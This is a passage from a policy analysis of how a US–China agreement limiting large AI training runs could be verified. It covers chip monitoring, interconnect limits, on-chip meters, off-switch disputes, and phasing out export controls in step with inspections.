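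Checking what the chips do is harder. A site with 100,000 B200s that claimed to serve ordinary users could secretly train a model with 10^27 FLOP in about four months. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar signals. But researchers achieved that accuracy with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software on an operator who disguises the work.

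Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 700 years to complete 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not have to see any code, and they could probably start with small changes to existing equipment. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research into them.

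Meters built into the chips would give inspectors more direct evidence. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Another would enclose the chip together with a separate processor that checks every instruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such systems would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in 2027, the earliest an agreement could rely on them would be between 2032 and 2035.

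Both governments have reasons to distrust monitored chips. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed any such access. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. A chip that openly sent information to foreign inspectors would confirm their fears.

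American officials would have the opposite worry, that Chinese engineers would open the chips and disable the monitoring. A chip can prove its location by answering signals with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The H100's existing operation counters are even less secure, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and operators can reach them through the chip's basic software.

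The features that would most reassure one side would alarm the other. A remote off switch would let Washington stop an open breakout, in which China expelled the inspectors and used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents to finish the training run in about nine days. Beijing could hardly accept one, because Washington could also use it to shut down Chinese banks and hospitals in a crisis over Taiwan. Mutual switches would be fairer, but Congress probably would not let Beijing install them in American data centres.

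The simplest way round the problem is to keep the monitoring outside the chip. Inspectors could use cameras, seals, cable limits and regular counts, which do not require either government to trust the other's electronics. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise argues that equipment need only reveal tampering, since no device can resist a determined government forever.

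Negotiators could also put the data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if China broke the agreement. The open run would then still take 22 days, because China could not use the new chips for it. China would value these chips less than chips at home. In the bargaining example, it would sign as long as monitored chips were worth more than a third as much to it as freely bought ones.

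### Lifting chip controls and keeping equipment controls

Like the MIRI draft, this design treats chips more leniently than machines because chips wear out sooner. It would also let Washington make the concession that, at least in the bargaining example, helps Beijing more than it hurts the United States.

But a run of a few months would end long before the chips wore out. If China hid 5% of its stock, the secret run would stay above 240 days only while its total stock was below about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so China could add at most about 1.25 million. The 880,000 H200-class chips that Washington has already approved would fit within that limit and give a run of about 280 days, but one unrestricted round of Blackwell purchases would exceed it.

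This design would therefore also need a limit on sales. If chips lasted five years, Washington could allow sales to China of about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year and keep the number of imported chips in use at about 1.25 million. Stopping the sales would reduce that number by about 250,000 a year, which would help against a slow violation but not a quick one.

China might also find the offer unattractive, since its one specific request in the trade talks was for memory. Permanent equipment controls would keep it dependent on purchases that Washington could stop at any time. If Beijing's main aim is an independent chip industry, lifting only the chip controls would be a reward that undermines that aim.

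### Phasing the controls out against verified steps

Under a phased agreement, each concession would depend on what inspectors had confirmed. With about 138,000 hidden chips, China would need 240 days to complete the secret training run. If inspectors can estimate the largest share of its chips that China might be hiding, dividing 138,000 by that share gives the largest total stock China could hold without being able to finish the run sooner.

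| Largest share that China might be hiding | Largest stock that passes the test (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million |
| 5% | 2.8 million |
| 3% | 4.6 million |
| 2% | 6.9 million |
| 1% | 13.8 million |

China's present stock would already be too large for a 10% share. If each country were limited to five million chips, inspectors would need to be confident that China was hiding less than 3%. They would need more confidence over time, because better training methods would reduce the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model.

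Inspectors would have to estimate the share by comparing the chips they could count with sales records, factory output and electricity use. Until China declared its smuggled chips, they could not rule out a share far above 5%. China's first step should therefore be a full declaration, in return for American promises not to punish the buyers or add new controls. MIRI's timetable suggests how quickly the rest could follow, with monitoring to begin on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by the tenth day for those of more than 1,000 and by the hundredth for those of more than 100. Smaller clusters, down to 16, would take until the second year. Smugglers tend to sell in small lots, so the chips easiest to hide would be among the last that inspectors found.

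Washington could begin with concessions it can withdraw quickly, such as easier rules for rented chips and servicing older machines. It could allow H200 sales after the declaration, and sales of memory and Blackwell chips after inspections had worked for some time. Delivering chips in yearly batches would also limit the damage from cheating. If the 2.2 million arrived over four years, China would have about 2.05 million after the first batch, and a secret run would still take about 320 days.

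Snapback would need a rule for deciding when China had cheated. If both governments had to agree, the accused could block the decision, as under the MIRI draft's rule for challenge inspections. If either could act alone, Washington could end the chip sales over an unrelated quarrel. One compromise would let either government suspend the next batch of chips for a fixed period, after which deliveries would resume unless inspectors had confirmed the violation. China would need an equal right to suspend inspections or resume its own projects if American deliveries stopped. Otherwise the clause would protect only the other side, as it did for Iran after 2018.

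American companies could also weaken the threat to stop licensed sales. Once Nvidia was earning billions of dollars a year from them, it would lobby against stopping them over ambiguous evidence, and a president might hesitate for fear of hurting the stock market.

The strongest objection is that China would reveal its data centres and smuggled chips at the start but receive the most valuable goods years later, when a different president might refuse to deliver them. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a 50% chance of cancellation with each new presidential term, China's total was +0.4 if access to chips began in July 2027. If access began three years later, China could expect only about 2.3 years of it in a ten-year agreement and its total would fall to −0.3, so it would refuse a deal that it would have signed without the delay.

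If half of the benefit began at signing and the other half after three years, China's total would rise to just above zero. H200-class chips are the obvious candidates for the early half, because a president could license them without a new law and the stock would still pass the 240-day test with 880,000 of them added. The United States would have to deliver the first of these chips before inspectors had finished looking for China's hidden chips.
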